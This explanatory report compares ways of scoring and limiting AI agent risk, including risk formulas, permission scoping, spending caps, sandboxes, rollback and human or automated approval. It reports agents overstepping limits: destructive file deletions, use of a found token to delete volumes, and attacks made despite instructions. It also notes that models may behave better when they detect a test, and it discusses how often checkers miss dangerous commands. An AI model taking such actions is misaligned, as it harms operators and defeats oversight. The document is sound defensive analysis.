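The Alliance's formula also deliberately has no separate term for how often the agent goes wrong. The Alliance reasons that threats keep changing, while the potential impact of a failure stays much the same. A run of lucky test results also can't lower a score based on the worst case.

The drawback is that the score doesn't fall when a model makes fewer mistakes. GPT-6 Astra made far fewer unauthorised transactions than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test of office work, but the refund agent would score 36 with either model. Autonomy partly stands in for likelihood, since a person who reviews each action can catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the agent makes.

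The formula counts other things more than once. The Alliance defines impact radius as the most harm that could plausibly follow from one failure, given the system's existing permissions and autonomy. Cutting the refund agent's permissions could therefore lower two of the four ratings. If the impact rating also fell to 1, the same change would bring the score to 8 instead of 16.

The Alliance's separate *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), published in June, does include likelihood, which it combines with impact and the measured success rate of simulated attacks. A measured rate is a better basis for a score than a rating, but the success rate of attacks doesn't measure how often the refund agent misreads the returns policy when an honest customer writes in.

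### OWASP's score for software flaws

OWASP's scoring system for agents, AIVSS, rates a flaw in an agent's software rather than the agent as a whole. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March. An assessor starts with the flaw's rating on CVSS, a standard severity scale for software flaws that runs from 0 to 10. The system then adds part of the remaining distance to 10, depending on what the agent can do:

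score = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T] × M

F is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tools, memory and contact with other agents. The assessor sets each factor at 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M reflects the controls already in place and runs from 0.67 to 1, so even excellent controls can reduce the score by at most a third.

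OWASP tells users not to average its scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are "critical". It still considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful, because 6.8 is medium and 7.2 is high.

That exception is hard to justify. Suppose a flaw has a CVSS rating of 6.0 and a working demonstration, and the agent has no controls that would lower M. If F is 2, the score is 6 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.97, or 6.8. If F is 3, it is 7.2. An assessor who rates two of the ten factors half a point higher moves the flaw into the high band. OWASP's team is drafting a decision tree to accompany the scores, and the tree may suit this kind of judgement better than decimals.

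AIVSS doesn't help much with the refund agent's ordinary mistakes. A misread returns window has no CVSS rating, so the retailer would have to invent the number that the rest of the calculation depends on.

### Expected harm in dollars

Banks have long estimated losses without ratings. The expected loss on a loan is the chance that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt that the bank would then lose, times the amount owed. A $1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss has an expected loss of $8,000. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this to agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the views in the paper are their own. Their formula is:

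expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

Severity is the size of each harm multiplied by its unrecoverable share. The recoverable share is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of fixing it once detected.

The retailer can apply this to late claims. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the agent starts misreading the returns window, and that the retailer takes 30 days to notice. The agent makes 200 wrong payments a day, so the blast radius is 6,000 payments. If the retailer finds half of them in time to ask for the money back, and half of the customers it asks return it, the recoverable share is 25%. Severity is then 75% of $40, or $30 a payment. The expected harm is 0.1 × $30 × 6,000 = $18,000 a year.

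This figure can be compared with the price of a control, unlike a score of 36. If weekly accounts cut the time to detection to seven days, the expected harm falls to $4,200 a year, so weekly accounts are worth up to $13,800 a year for this fault alone. They are worth somewhat more if customers are more willing to return a recent payment.

### Where the comparison with loans strains

Banks can estimate default rates from long records of similar loans. But Nagaraj and Lee point out that there are few records of agents' harmful actions, and that past rates predict poorly when attackers adapt to each new defence. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. The retailer's 10% was a guess, so every result calculated from it is partly a guess.

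The three factors also tend to get worse together, so multiplying their averages can understate the expected loss. An attack makes harmful actions more likely, and the attacker may also suppress the logs that would reveal them and gain access to more systems. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions, 3% of which came under attack. In those sessions, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rose from 0.4% to 18%, the recoverable share fell from 85% to 25%, and the blast radius grew by a factor of 2.5. Multiplying the average of each factor gave an expected loss of $838 a session, but the average loss in the simulation was $1,775.

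Nagaraj and Lee chose these inputs for illustration, so the gap between $838 and $1,775 is not an estimate for any real agent. The error itself is general, and it doesn't require an attacker. Suppose the retailer has two kinds of day:

| | Nine days in ten | One day in ten, before a holiday weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fault starts | 1% | 10%, because of new promotions |
| Wrong $40 payments before somebody stops it | 500 | 5,000, because staff are away |
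| Share of the money lost for good | 20% | 80% |
| Expected loss for the day | $40 | $16,000 |

The expected loss averages $1,636 a day, but averaging each row first and then multiplying the averages gives $188. Almost all of the risk comes from days when all the factors are worse at once, and separate averages don't show that the factors worsen together. The Alliance's formula has the same weakness because it gives the agent the same ratings every day of the year.

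Another difference from loans is that no single reserve can absorb every unexpectedly large loss an agent causes. A bank holds capital against loan losses, and a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises. The retailer could hold cash to cover wrong refunds, but cash can't undo the disclosure of an address to a violent former partner. The retailer's other defences aren't interchangeable either, since extra hours of clerks' time can't lengthen its own bank's cancellation window.

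Nagaraj and Lee prove, in a simplified model, that only prevention can bring irreversible harm within a strict limit, however much is spent on detection and reversibility. The result depends heavily on their assumption that human review can't intercept the irreversible action, yet in their own simulation review blocks most of the harmful actions it covers. A clerk who reads an email before the agent sends it can stop a leak, so the result is convincing for checks made after an action but much less so for checks made before it.

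### Adding a range

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* recommends replacing ratings with ranges and probability distributions. For the late claims, the retailer might estimate a 5% to 20% chance of the fault each year, 7 to 60 days to detect it, and a permanent loss of 60% to 90% of the money. Multiplying the low figures gives an expected loss of $1,680 a year, and multiplying the high ones gives $86,400.

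Unlike a single score of 36, this wide range shows how little the retailer knows. It also helps the retailer decide what to find out next. Uncertainty about detection time changes the estimate by a factor of nearly nine, compared with four for the chance of the fault and only 1.5 for recovery, so the retailer would learn most by finding out how quickly its accounts department would notice.

If the three quantities were independent, both ends of the range would be unlikely, because all three would have to be extreme at once. The holiday weekend is a reason to think the high end is more likely than independence would imply.

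### Setting a separate limit on the worst case

Expected harm can still hide how severe a loss would be. A 0.1% chance each year of losing $20 million has an expected cost of $20,000 a year, about the same as the late claims. The retailer could absorb the late claims every year, but the $20 million loss might put it out of business.

In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the worst 1% of sessions lost about $166,000 each on average and accounted for more than 90% of all losses. Many firms would set a limit on the loss that 99% of sessions stay below, which was about $17,000 with no controls. Adding review and reversibility brought that figure below the $2,500 that Nagaraj and Lee had chosen as acceptable. The average loss in the worst 1% of sessions stayed above that amount because a few irreversible transfers of around $80,000 always got through. A firm that checked only the 99% figure would have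 approved an agent that still occasionally lost tens of thousands of dollars in a session.

Limits on probability can also mislead if nobody multiplies them by the number of actions. If the retailer allowed one irreversible disaster in every 1,000 sessions, which sounds fairly strict, it would be accepting 730 disasters a year across its 730,000 refund requests.

In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and memory. They apply a worst-case rule, so a single 3 puts the agent in the top tier however low its other ratings are. They also calculate an average to help separate low risk from medium, but under their published rules it never changes the result, because any 2 already makes an agent at least medium risk and an agent with no 2s or 3s has an average of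 exactly 1.

This caution puts too many agents in the top tier. The refund agent belongs there because it can execute transactions, and it stays there after the retailer's two changes. But any public-facing agent can get a 3 for blast radius, so a chatbot that only tells customers the opening hours could end up in the same tier. If all of a retailer's agents dealt with the public, the tiers would no longer rank them.

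A limit in real units avoids this. The retailer might decide that no single fault may cost more than $100,000 before somebody stops it. At $500 per request, the agent reaches that limit after 200 requests, or 2.4 hours, so the retailer needs a way to stop the agent within that time, even at night. If a clerk must approve any request above $100, the retailer has 12 hours.

Harms that have no sensible price need their own limits, such as one customer's record per session. Nagaraj and Lee object to converting every harm into dollars, because a fixed dollar value for a leaked record hides a value judgement. Separate limits still require that judgement, but the retailer's managers can see it and debate it.

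### Checking scores against outcomes

The Alliance's white paper doesn't compare its scores with later losses, and Nagaraj and Lee describe calibrating their own formula to real deployments as the central open problem. An organisation can make some checks itself, and the easiest is to have two people score the same agents independently. If one person gives an agent 24 and the other gives it 54, the score isn't reliable enough to base decisions on.

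Forecasts of frequent errors are easy to check too. Suppose the retailer expects 1 refund in 1,000 to be wrong. A clerk who rechecks 200 randomly chosen refunds a day will cover 6,000 in a month and should find about six errors. Finding 15 would be strong evidence that the forecast is too low. The retailer can check ranges in a similar way. If it makes twenty forecasts, each with a range it believes is 90% likely to contain the answer, about eighteen of the ranges should contain it. If only twelve do, the retailer has been overconfident and should widen its ranges.

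None of this works for rare disasters. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to rule out a 0.1% annual chance of one. Running 3,000 copies of the agent for one year would not be a substitute, because the copies share the same faults.

Comparing the harm caused by agents in the high and low tiers is a poor test of the score, because the high tier also gets the strictest controls. If the controls work, high-tier agents may cause no more harm than low-tier ones, even if the score ranked their risks correctly. The retailer can avoid this problem by testing agents from every tier under the same controls, in an environment where their actions have no real consequences. In live use, it can count the harmful actions that its controls blocked along with those that got through.

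## Which limits shrink the damage, and what do they cost?

A $100,000 ceiling on the cost of any one fault has no effect unless something stops the agent from exceeding it. A clerk could judge every refund, but many limits work without anyone judging individual actions, so they cost little to run around the clock. However, a limit that blocks wrong refunds will sometimes block correct ones too.

### Instructions and enforced limits

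The easiest limit to set is an instruction, such as "never pay more than $500". Instructions help, but GPT-6 Astra still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs when its instructions ruled out internet access. If the refund agent ignored its payment limit at that rate, it would do so eight times a day.

IMDA's framework compares instructions with checks by another model and with fixed rules in the surrounding system. Applied to the retailer, the comparison looks like this:

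| Where the limit sits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | "Never pay more than $500" | The agent may misread it or set it aside |
| In a second model | A model scans outgoing emails for private data | It misses some leaks and blocks some honest emails |
| In the surrounding software | The payment system rejects anything above $500 | It covers only what somebody can define exactly |

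An agent has to remember an instruction and apply it correctly every time, alongside its other inputs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's software can also lose the user's constraints when it condenses a long conversation. A $500 limit in the payment system applies after the agent has made its choice. It rejects a $501 payment whether the agent misread a decimal point, was deceived by a customer or runs on a new model that makes more mistakes, so the limit works regardless of the model's error rate.

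IMDA prefers fixed rules for higher-risk actions, partly because users write inconsistent prompts, while a system rule is the same for everybody. It accepts that a checking model can work better where nobody can write an exact rule, as with harmful content. For example, a $500 payment limit is easier to program than a ban on insulting emails.

### Narrow and expiring permissions

Most organisations fall far short of least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts held by people and programs used 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. An agent may try unneeded permissions that a clerk might ignore, as the PocketOS agent did with the token it found.

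Companies usually give people permissions by role because reissuing a clerk's access for every task would be impractical. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents can get permissions by task instead, since an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the task. It adds that an agent can't misuse a credential that nobody issued, however cleverly it reasons. This holds only if the agent can't get other credentials. The software can also misjudge which permissions a task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more access than the user intended.

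The same paper distinguishes five levels at which to restrict an agent, from the tools it can see to the authority it can pass on:

| Level | A limit for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Tools it can see | No tool for closing accounts |
| Whether this step needs the tool | No payments until it has opened a claim |
| Details of the call | Refunds only to the original card, emails only to the address on the record |
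| Data it gets back | The order, without the home address |
| Delegation | A helper agent can read one claim and pay nothing |

Restricting the details of each call is probably the most effective limit for the retailer. Letting the agent open only the record attached to the request, and email only the address on that record, lowers both the likelihood and the reach of its gravest possible mistake, which is sending a customer's details to a stranger. The restriction fails if the record is wrong, for instance because a former partner still reads the inbox. Customers who have changed cards or email addresses must also wait for a clerk. If 2% of customers have, that is 40 people a day. *Authorization Architectures* recommends counting such false refusals, and the delay and extra work for users, alongside the attacks a restriction prevents.

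An expiry date limits how long a forgotten credential stays dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) let developers set expiry dates on their projects' API keys and let administrators enforce a maximum lifetime for new ones. If Crane's token had expired once its work on the web domains was finished, it would no longer have worked when the PocketOS agent found it. But an expiry date gives no protection while the key still works, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. An expiry date will also stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong if nobody has arranged a replacement key.

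### Sandboxes and separate systems

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, and so does keeping test systems apart from live ones. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nesting barriers that isolate the program, then its files, then restrict its network access, request rate and budget. If a command escapes one barrier, the next may still contain it. They observe that the sandbox in OpenAI's Codex makes a fully automatic mode reasonable because it bounds the damage. According to IMDA, developers at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, can likewise choose a sandbox in which a coding agent runs some commands without constantly asking for approval.

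Tighter barriers also remove abilities the agent needs, and Huang and Zhou consider finding the tightest workable sandbox the designer's main problem. Codex's Windows sandbox shows that a barrier can be both too loose and too disruptive. Gadget Hacks describes a complaint from February that the sandbox's accounts could read every folder under the computer's user directory, not just the active project. Users also blamed the sandbox's permission changes for breaking remote logins, protected video in a browser and a craft-cutting program.

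The retailer's test agent needs credentials that the live payment system rejects and a network that cannot reach that system, because different names alone don't separate test systems from live ones. The test database also needs invented customers. A copy of the live database would contain real email addresses, and a test agent with a working email tool could write to all 300,000 customers. The expense is in maintaining a second system that stays similar enough to the live one for the tests to be informative.

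### What OpenAI changed after the deletions

The GPT-5.6 deletions mostly happened when users had turned the sandbox off, so a stronger sandbox would not have been enough. Slashdot reports that in July Sottiaux promised to update the developer message (OpenAI's standing instructions to the model), steer more users towards safer permission modes, and add safeguards to the harness. By late August, according to Renascence's summary, Codex verified the target of every deletion command and could no longer enter full-access mode by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a brief second-hand account, adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system settings such as HOME for temporary folders, and trained its models further against destructive behaviour.

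The new instructions and training make the mistake less likely, while the sandbox limits what it can destroy. For someone who deliberately chooses full access, the check on deletion targets matters most, because it doesn't require the model to notice its own error. But it may miss disguised deletions like the one in the Opus 5 incident. None of these accounts gives the rate of accidental deletions before and after the changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

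### Caps, rate limits and automatic stops

A spending cap holds any payment that would take the agent's total over a set amount. The retailer normally pays out about $3,300 an hour, so it might set a cap of $5,000 in any 60 minutes. The table compares limits under two faults, each lasting six hours. In one, the agent pays the maximum on every request, and in the other, it pays the same claim once a second.

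| Limit | Maximum on every request | Same claim every second | Who waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 per payment | $250,000 | $10.8 million | Customers with claims above $500 |
| $100 per payment | $50,000 | $2.16 million | Customers with claims above $100 |
| $500 per payment and $5,000 an hour | $30,000 | $30,000 | Also customers in busy hours |
| The same, but the agent stops when it reaches the cap | $5,000 | $5,000 | Everyone, until somebody restarts it |

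The hourly cap is effective because it limits the total directly, so the retailer no longer has to guess how fast a faulty agent might pay. But the cap must cover the whole refund account, because ten copies of the agent with a $5,000 cap each could pay $50,000 an hour.

The hourly cap delays refunds to honest customers when requests surge. Suppose requests double for five hours after a holiday. The agent should pay $6,667 an hour but can pay only $5,000, so about 208 refunds are waiting by the end. Clearing the backlog takes another five hours once requests return to normal. The retailer could raise the cap for holidays, but a serious fault is also most likely on those days.

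A cap also misses slow losses. Paying late claims adds at most $333 an hour, which leaves the hourly total well below the $5,000 cap, so regular accounts are still the better defence against that mistake.

A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given period instead of dollars, so it suits harms that aren't measured in money. If the email system sends at most 150 of the agent's messages an hour, a refusal meant for one customer but addressed to all 300,000 reaches only 900 people in six hours. The agent normally sends about 83 messages an hour, so the limit causes little delay on ordinary days.

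IMDA describes a more elaborate spending limit at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the company caps the bank transfer at total base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the cap and blocks any that exceed it. The hardware also holds the employees' bank details, and the agent receives only reference codes. A cap tied to a known total can be much tighter than the retailer's, since payroll is far more predictable than refunds. The case study doesn't include the number of errors the system has blocked.

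An automatic stop shortens the time between detecting a fault and ending it. It might trigger when the agent reaches a cap, tries to open a forbidden record, or repeats a call too many times. IMDA suggests leaving minor alerts for a scheduled review, but halting the agent after a serious one until a person has checked it. At the retailer, a false alarm at 3 a.m. could leave 500 customers waiting until staff arrive at nine. If the agent continued under the cap for two hours before stopping, a short busy spell wouldn't shut it down, and a fault would cost at most $10,000.

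### Delayed deletion and independent backups

Delayed deletion hides data at once but erases it later, so mistaken deletions are easier to reverse, though no less frequent. It works only if the delay applies to every way of deleting data. At Railway, it had covered the website but not the commands that agents use. The delay also has to be longer than people take to notice a mistake. The company pays for the extra storage and has to make an exception when a customer makes a legally binding request to erase their data.

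Some operations delete data without being labelled as deletions, so it also helps to hold back all changes. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the originals until the user accepts them, and takes snapshots along the way. If an agent emptied a home directory, the originals would survive until the user approved the change. The user has to review the changes, which becomes tedious if there are thousands.

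A backup is independent if no credential the agent could obtain can delete it. PocketOS's customers got their data back because Railway had such a copy. Hourly backups would limit the retailer's loss to about 83 refund requests, compared with 2,000 for nightly backups.

Restoring a backup can itself cause losses. Suppose that at noon the retailer restores a backup made at midnight. By then the agent has paid about 1,000 refunds that the restored database has no record of. If the agent works through the morning's emails again, it pays another $40,000 to customers who already have their money.

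### Experiments with undo and rollback

An agent can repeat a payment when its software restores an earlier state. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that sends a bank transfer and is then restored to a checkpoint saved just before the transfer. The agent prepares the transfer again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment. A conventional program would normally reuse the old number, which lets the bank recognise the duplicate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several systems and finds that restoring a checkpoint can repeat outside actions unless the software records which ones it has already released. For the retailer, a simple fix is to have the payment system derive the reference number from the claim number and refuse to pay the same reference twice.

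Few systems can undo much. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, and mechanisms for reversing outside effects such as payments were even rarer.

Undoing an agent's changes to its own files is more promising. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that let a coding agent return to a checkpoint of its choice when it got stuck. The system restored both the files and the conversation, and kept a note of what the agent had learned from the failed attempt. The researchers tested it on 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checked in order. After each failed submission, the agent learned which requirement it had failed first. All the runs below used GPT-5.4.

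| What happened when the agent got stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It carried on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| It rewound files and conversation, and kept the note | 87.8% |
| It rewound files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| It rewound files and conversation, without the note | 51.2% |
| It rewound the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |

Rewinding only the conversation was worse than not rewinding, because the agent lost its record of changes that were still in place. Some chat tools let users delete the last few turns. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that this doesn't undo file writes or messages to outside systems, though a user might reasonably assume it does.

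In one task, run with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, a wrong setting overwrote six deliberately damaged test files that the agent was supposed to preserve. An agent that carried on made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. Starting from scratch recovered the originals but threw away the completed repairs. All 26 such attempts failed. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the mistake, kept its earlier repairs and finished the task.

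The gain may be smaller on other tasks, since Zhuang and colleagues built these themselves. On an existing test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. The agent also received a signal from a checking program when it had failed, but the refund agent gets no such signal when it misreads the returns window. AgentRewind restores only the files in a project folder, so it can't reverse a payment or recall an email.

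When an action can't be undone, the alternative is to delay it until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that sorts an agent's actions by how reversible they are. When an agent books a trip, the system makes the hotel reservation immediately, because the reservation can be cancelled, but holds the confirmation email. If the flight booking then fails, the system cancels the hotel and discards the email.

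The researchers had a program abandon 100 tasks for each of five reasons, such as a failed tool or a timeout. They then counted how many emails from those 500 tasks went out anyway.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Atomix: hold the email until the task succeeds | 0 |
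| Atomix, with the email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Every method also sent all 500 emails from tasks that succeeded. The zero mainly confirms that the software works as designed, and two other methods that held the email also got zero. The 300 matters more in practice because labelling is hard, as Sufi found when he often disagreed with the AI-drafted labels.

Holding actions back doesn't make them correct either. If the refund agent pays $400 on a $40 claim, nothing fails, so Atomix would release the payment. *Cordon* (Dong, 2026) adds a check of the whole sequence of actions before anything leaves the system. This check reduced irreversible failures but added some delay and extra approvals, both modest according to the paper.

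In a separate test, Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail while GPT-4.1 handled 30 simulated customer service tasks for a shop. Atomix completed 17 tasks without leftovers or duplicates. Restoring a checkpoint and retrying completed 16, which is no real difference, and the other methods completed two at most. Checkpoints may therefore be enough to finish a job after a technical fault, but they are a poor way to control payments and emails.

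### Staged rollout

A staged rollout limits an agent's reach while the likelihood of error is still uncertain. IMDA reports that when GovTech introduced two coding agents in October 2025, it let only its own staff use them, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. GovTech used the time to build central logging and a list of approved tools. By May 2026, it was beginning to extend the agents to other agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow.

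Early users are rarely typical. GovTech's were developers it could train, so their experience may not predict what contractors will do. Rare faults probably won't appear in a small trial. The delay also means more work for clerks. While the retailer's agent handles only 100 refunds a day, they must settle the other 1,900, which takes about 32 hours of work a day at a minute each. IMDA recommends reviewing a system again after a change of model or tools, so a retailer that updates its agent often may never finish the rollout.

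### Checking that a limit exists

Crane believed that the PocketOS token could only manage domains. Trying to delete a worthless test volume with it would have shown that it could also delete volumes. The retailer can test the agent's own credentials in the same way, by trying to pay $501, pay one claim twice, open an unrelated record, and email an address that isn't on file. A short program should make these attempts directly. If a tester instead asks the agent to make them and it declines, the tester learns how the model responds but not whether the payment system would have blocked the payment.

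Testing a fixed rule takes much less work than testing the agent, because the rule produces the same result for the same request every time. Trying payments of $499, $500 and $501, then two payments of $450, covers most of what could be wrong with a $500 payment limit, until somebody changes the settings.

Limits on what an agent may disclose are harder to test because people can ask for the same fact in many ways. IMDA describes how Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments. The testers used seven accounts and four subject areas, and logged in as users with restricted access. For example, a user cleared only for property data might lead up to a question about a hotel's revenue over several turns. The testers compared the replies with those authorised users got. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions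 to see whether it would complete them.

Dangerous tests should run on a disposable copy, as the loss of the 700 GB home directory in August showed. Tom's Hardware attributes that loss to a mix-up between variables, similar to the HOME mistake.

A backup needs a trial restore, ideally by someone using only what would survive if the agent destroyed everything its credentials let it reach. That person should record how old the newest restored data is and how long the restore takes, then confirm that the agent doesn't repeat refunds that are missing from the restored data.

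The retailer should rehearse a shutdown at night, without warning the staff on call. It should time the rehearsal from the first alarm to the last payment, because stopping the agent's program may not stop payments already in the bank's queue. If the rehearsal takes three hours, which is longer than the 2.4 hours that the $100,000 ceiling allows, the retailer has to rely on the hourly cap.

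## When should a person or an automated checker approve an action first?

An approval checkpoint lets a person or a second model judge whether a particular refund is right, which a fixed limit can't do. For example, if a customer sends a photo of a cracked plate, a payment cap applies equally whether or not the plate was already cracked when it arrived. But a checkpoint costs money and delays correct refunds, and it helps only if the reviewer notices the mistakes.

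### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost when:

chance of error × loss × share of errors caught > cost of the review

Suppose the refund agent wants to pay $500 and there is a 1% chance that the payment is wrong. Without a review, the expected loss is $5. A clerk can check the payment in two minutes, which costs $1 at $30 an hour. A reviewer who catches 89% of wrong payments saves $4.45 on average, which is more than the review costs. A reviewer who catches 13.6% saves only $0.68, which is less. Both catch rates come from a study of coding agents that Anthropic published in August 2026.

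At a 1% error rate, the better reviewer should check every refund above about $112. The worse reviewer would be worth using only for refunds above $735, which is more than the agent can pay. Checking an average $40 refund isn't worth $1, because even a perfect reviewer would save only $0.40 per check.

Reviewers also make mistakes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds the expected cost of those mistakes to the cost of the reviewer's time. It shows that handing over a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. If the agent gets 99% of refunds right, a clerk who decides the same claims from scratch and gets 98% right will add errors. The retailer might still save money, because a customer whose claim the clerk wrongly refuses will complain and can still get the money, while few customers report being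 overpaid.

The same paper shows that when there is time to review only some cases, it is best to review those with the largest expected saving. These aren't always the largest payments. A $500 refund with a 0.1% chance of error has an expected loss of $0.50, while a $150 refund with a 2% chance has an expected loss of $3.

A review also delays other work more when the reviewer is busy. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this delay, so an error has to be more likely or more harmful before a review is worthwhile. This is a problem for the retailer, because faults are most likely on its busiest days.

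### Losses too large to average

The rule is a poor guide to rare disasters because it depends on probabilities far too small for the retailer to measure by testing. Suppose losing the customer database would cost $20 million, and a $1 review catches 89% of the commands that would delete it. If a command has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the database, the review saves $17.80 on average. If the chance is one in 100 million, the review saves $0.18, less than its $1 cost.

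A reviewer who catches 89% of dangerous commands still misses about one in nine, and the first one missed may put the retailer out of business. A fixed rule is better here. The agent's credentials should not allow it to delete the database, whatever anyone estimates or approves. A person who needs to delete it can use separate credentials.

Huang and Zhou recommend first applying the rules that forbid actions, then the rules that allow low-risk actions, and asking a person to review only the remaining actions. The retailer might forbid deletions and emails to addresses that aren't on file, allow small refunds that match an order, and have a clerk review the rest. Claude Code's automated checker has similar "hard denies", which include sending code or secrets outside the organisation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a user who wants such an action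 has to leave that mode or run the command personally.

The agent also has to request approval before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request made after an irreversible action "notification rather than control".

### How many dangerous commands people stop

Claude Code used to ask its users for approval before it ran most commands, and Anthropic reports that they approved 97% of these prompts. This doesn't prove that users were careless, since a perfectly careful user would have approved just as many if 97% of the commands were harmless. Measuring users' vigilance requires knowing which commands were dangerous.

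Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated checker, called auto mode. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

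| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

A tired person who reviews whatever the checker has passed is a weak backup. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the checker missed, or about 5%, so adding their review would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

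The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Some of that decline may reflect differences between people rather than declining vigilance, because a tester who gets through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results, since it sells Claude Code, built the checker, and published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most plans. The testers were also not protecting their own work, so developers guarding a company's live database might well do better than 13.6%. A checker will probably also spot clearly dangerous commands more easily than ambiguous ones. Still, the gap is so wide that the checker would probably do better than people on this type of command even after a large correction. Willison (2026), an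 independent developer, accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts, but notes that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sample contains only flagged sessions, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

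### Why people approve things they should stop

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

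Approving a command takes one click, but finding out what it does can take minutes. People who tire of approval prompts may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue, or turn them off. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported cases of agents damaging files. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not which files the command would change.

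Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. A company could therefore be making a mistake if it gives an agent more freedom because of a long run of approvals. The study also suggests that approval prompts should show whether the action is reversible.

Better prompts seem to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 people to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user had said that an auditor should receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoices. The recipient was approved and the file name looked harmless, so a reviewer who saw only the request could not tell where the file's contents came from.

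With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. With a version that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, they approved 24.2%, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The typical decision took 33 seconds with this last version and 16 seconds with the conventional prompt.

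By the cost rule, the extra 17 seconds would be worthwhile for a $500 refund but not for a $40 one, if the retailer's clerks improved by the same amount and each refund had a 1% chance of error. The time costs $0.14 at $30 an hour, and the better prompt would save a further $1.54 on the larger refund and $0.12 on the smaller.

The better prompt also raised the share of legitimate requests that people refused from 8.3% to 14.2%. If clerks reviewed all 2,000 daily refunds and refused legitimate ones at the higher rate, they would wrongly refuse about 280 customers a day to catch some of the 20 wrong payments. Real clerks would probably refuse fewer, because half the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious.

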